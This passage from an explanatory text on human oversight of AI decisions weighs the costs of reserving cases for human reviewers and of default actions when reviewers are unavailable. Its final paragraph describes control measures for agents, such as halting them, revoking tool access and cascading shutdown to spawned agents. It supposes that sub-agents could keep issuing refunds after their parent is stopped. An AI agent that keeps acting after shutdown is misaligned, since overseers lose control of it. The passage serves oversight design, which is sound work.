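Reid and colleagues would also set aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves, which keeps reviewers in practice and supplies new examples for training the AI. Bainbridge proposed much the same for plant operators in 1983, and the colonoscopy study gives some reason to think that doctors lose skill without practice. Neither shows how many cases people need to handle to keep their skills.

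Reserving cases for a human leads to more errors if the AI is better at them. Suppose the shop gives its clerk 500 ordinary claims a month, and the clerk gets 92% right where the AI would get 97.8%. That makes 29 extra errors a month, or $1,740 at $60 each. This may be a reasonable amount to pay for having someone who can take over, but the customers whose claims the clerk gets wrong pay part of it. The shop could avoid these errors by having the clerk decide without help, then comparing the clerk's answer with the AI's before anything takes effect.

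### When nobody answers

Every gate needs a default for when the reviewer is asleep, ill or overwhelmed. In the Swedish trial, software failures left 342 scans without an AI analysis, and radiologists read them in the usual way. That default was safe because the old procedure still existed and staff were still there to run it, which wouldn't be the case in an organisation that had let its reviewers go.

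Stopping is often the right default, but not always. Pausing a payment for an hour usually harms nobody, but a robotaxi that stops at a dark junction can hold up an ambulance. A designer has to consider what the pause will do and whom it will affect.

By the earlier figures, the $50,000 payment should wait if the clerk will answer within two hours. If the clerk will not return for 12 hours, waiting costs $1,440 and review saves only $250 on average, so a rule that releases the payment overnight looks better.

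But those figures hold only if the chance of error stays at 1%. A fraudster who learns that the shop releases unanswered payments at night will send invoices at night, and the chance of error will rise. If it reaches 6%, review saves $1,500 on average and waiting becomes slightly cheaper. The shop would do better to send the request to a second person after an hour, or to use a payment method that it can reverse until morning.

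People also need a way to stop agents that nobody is watching. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the power to halt an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo actions that have not yet taken full effect. When one agent has started others, shutting it down should shut them down too, and each should have a time limit in case the shutdown fails. Otherwise, when the clerk stops the refund agent, the agents it started may keep issuing refunds.
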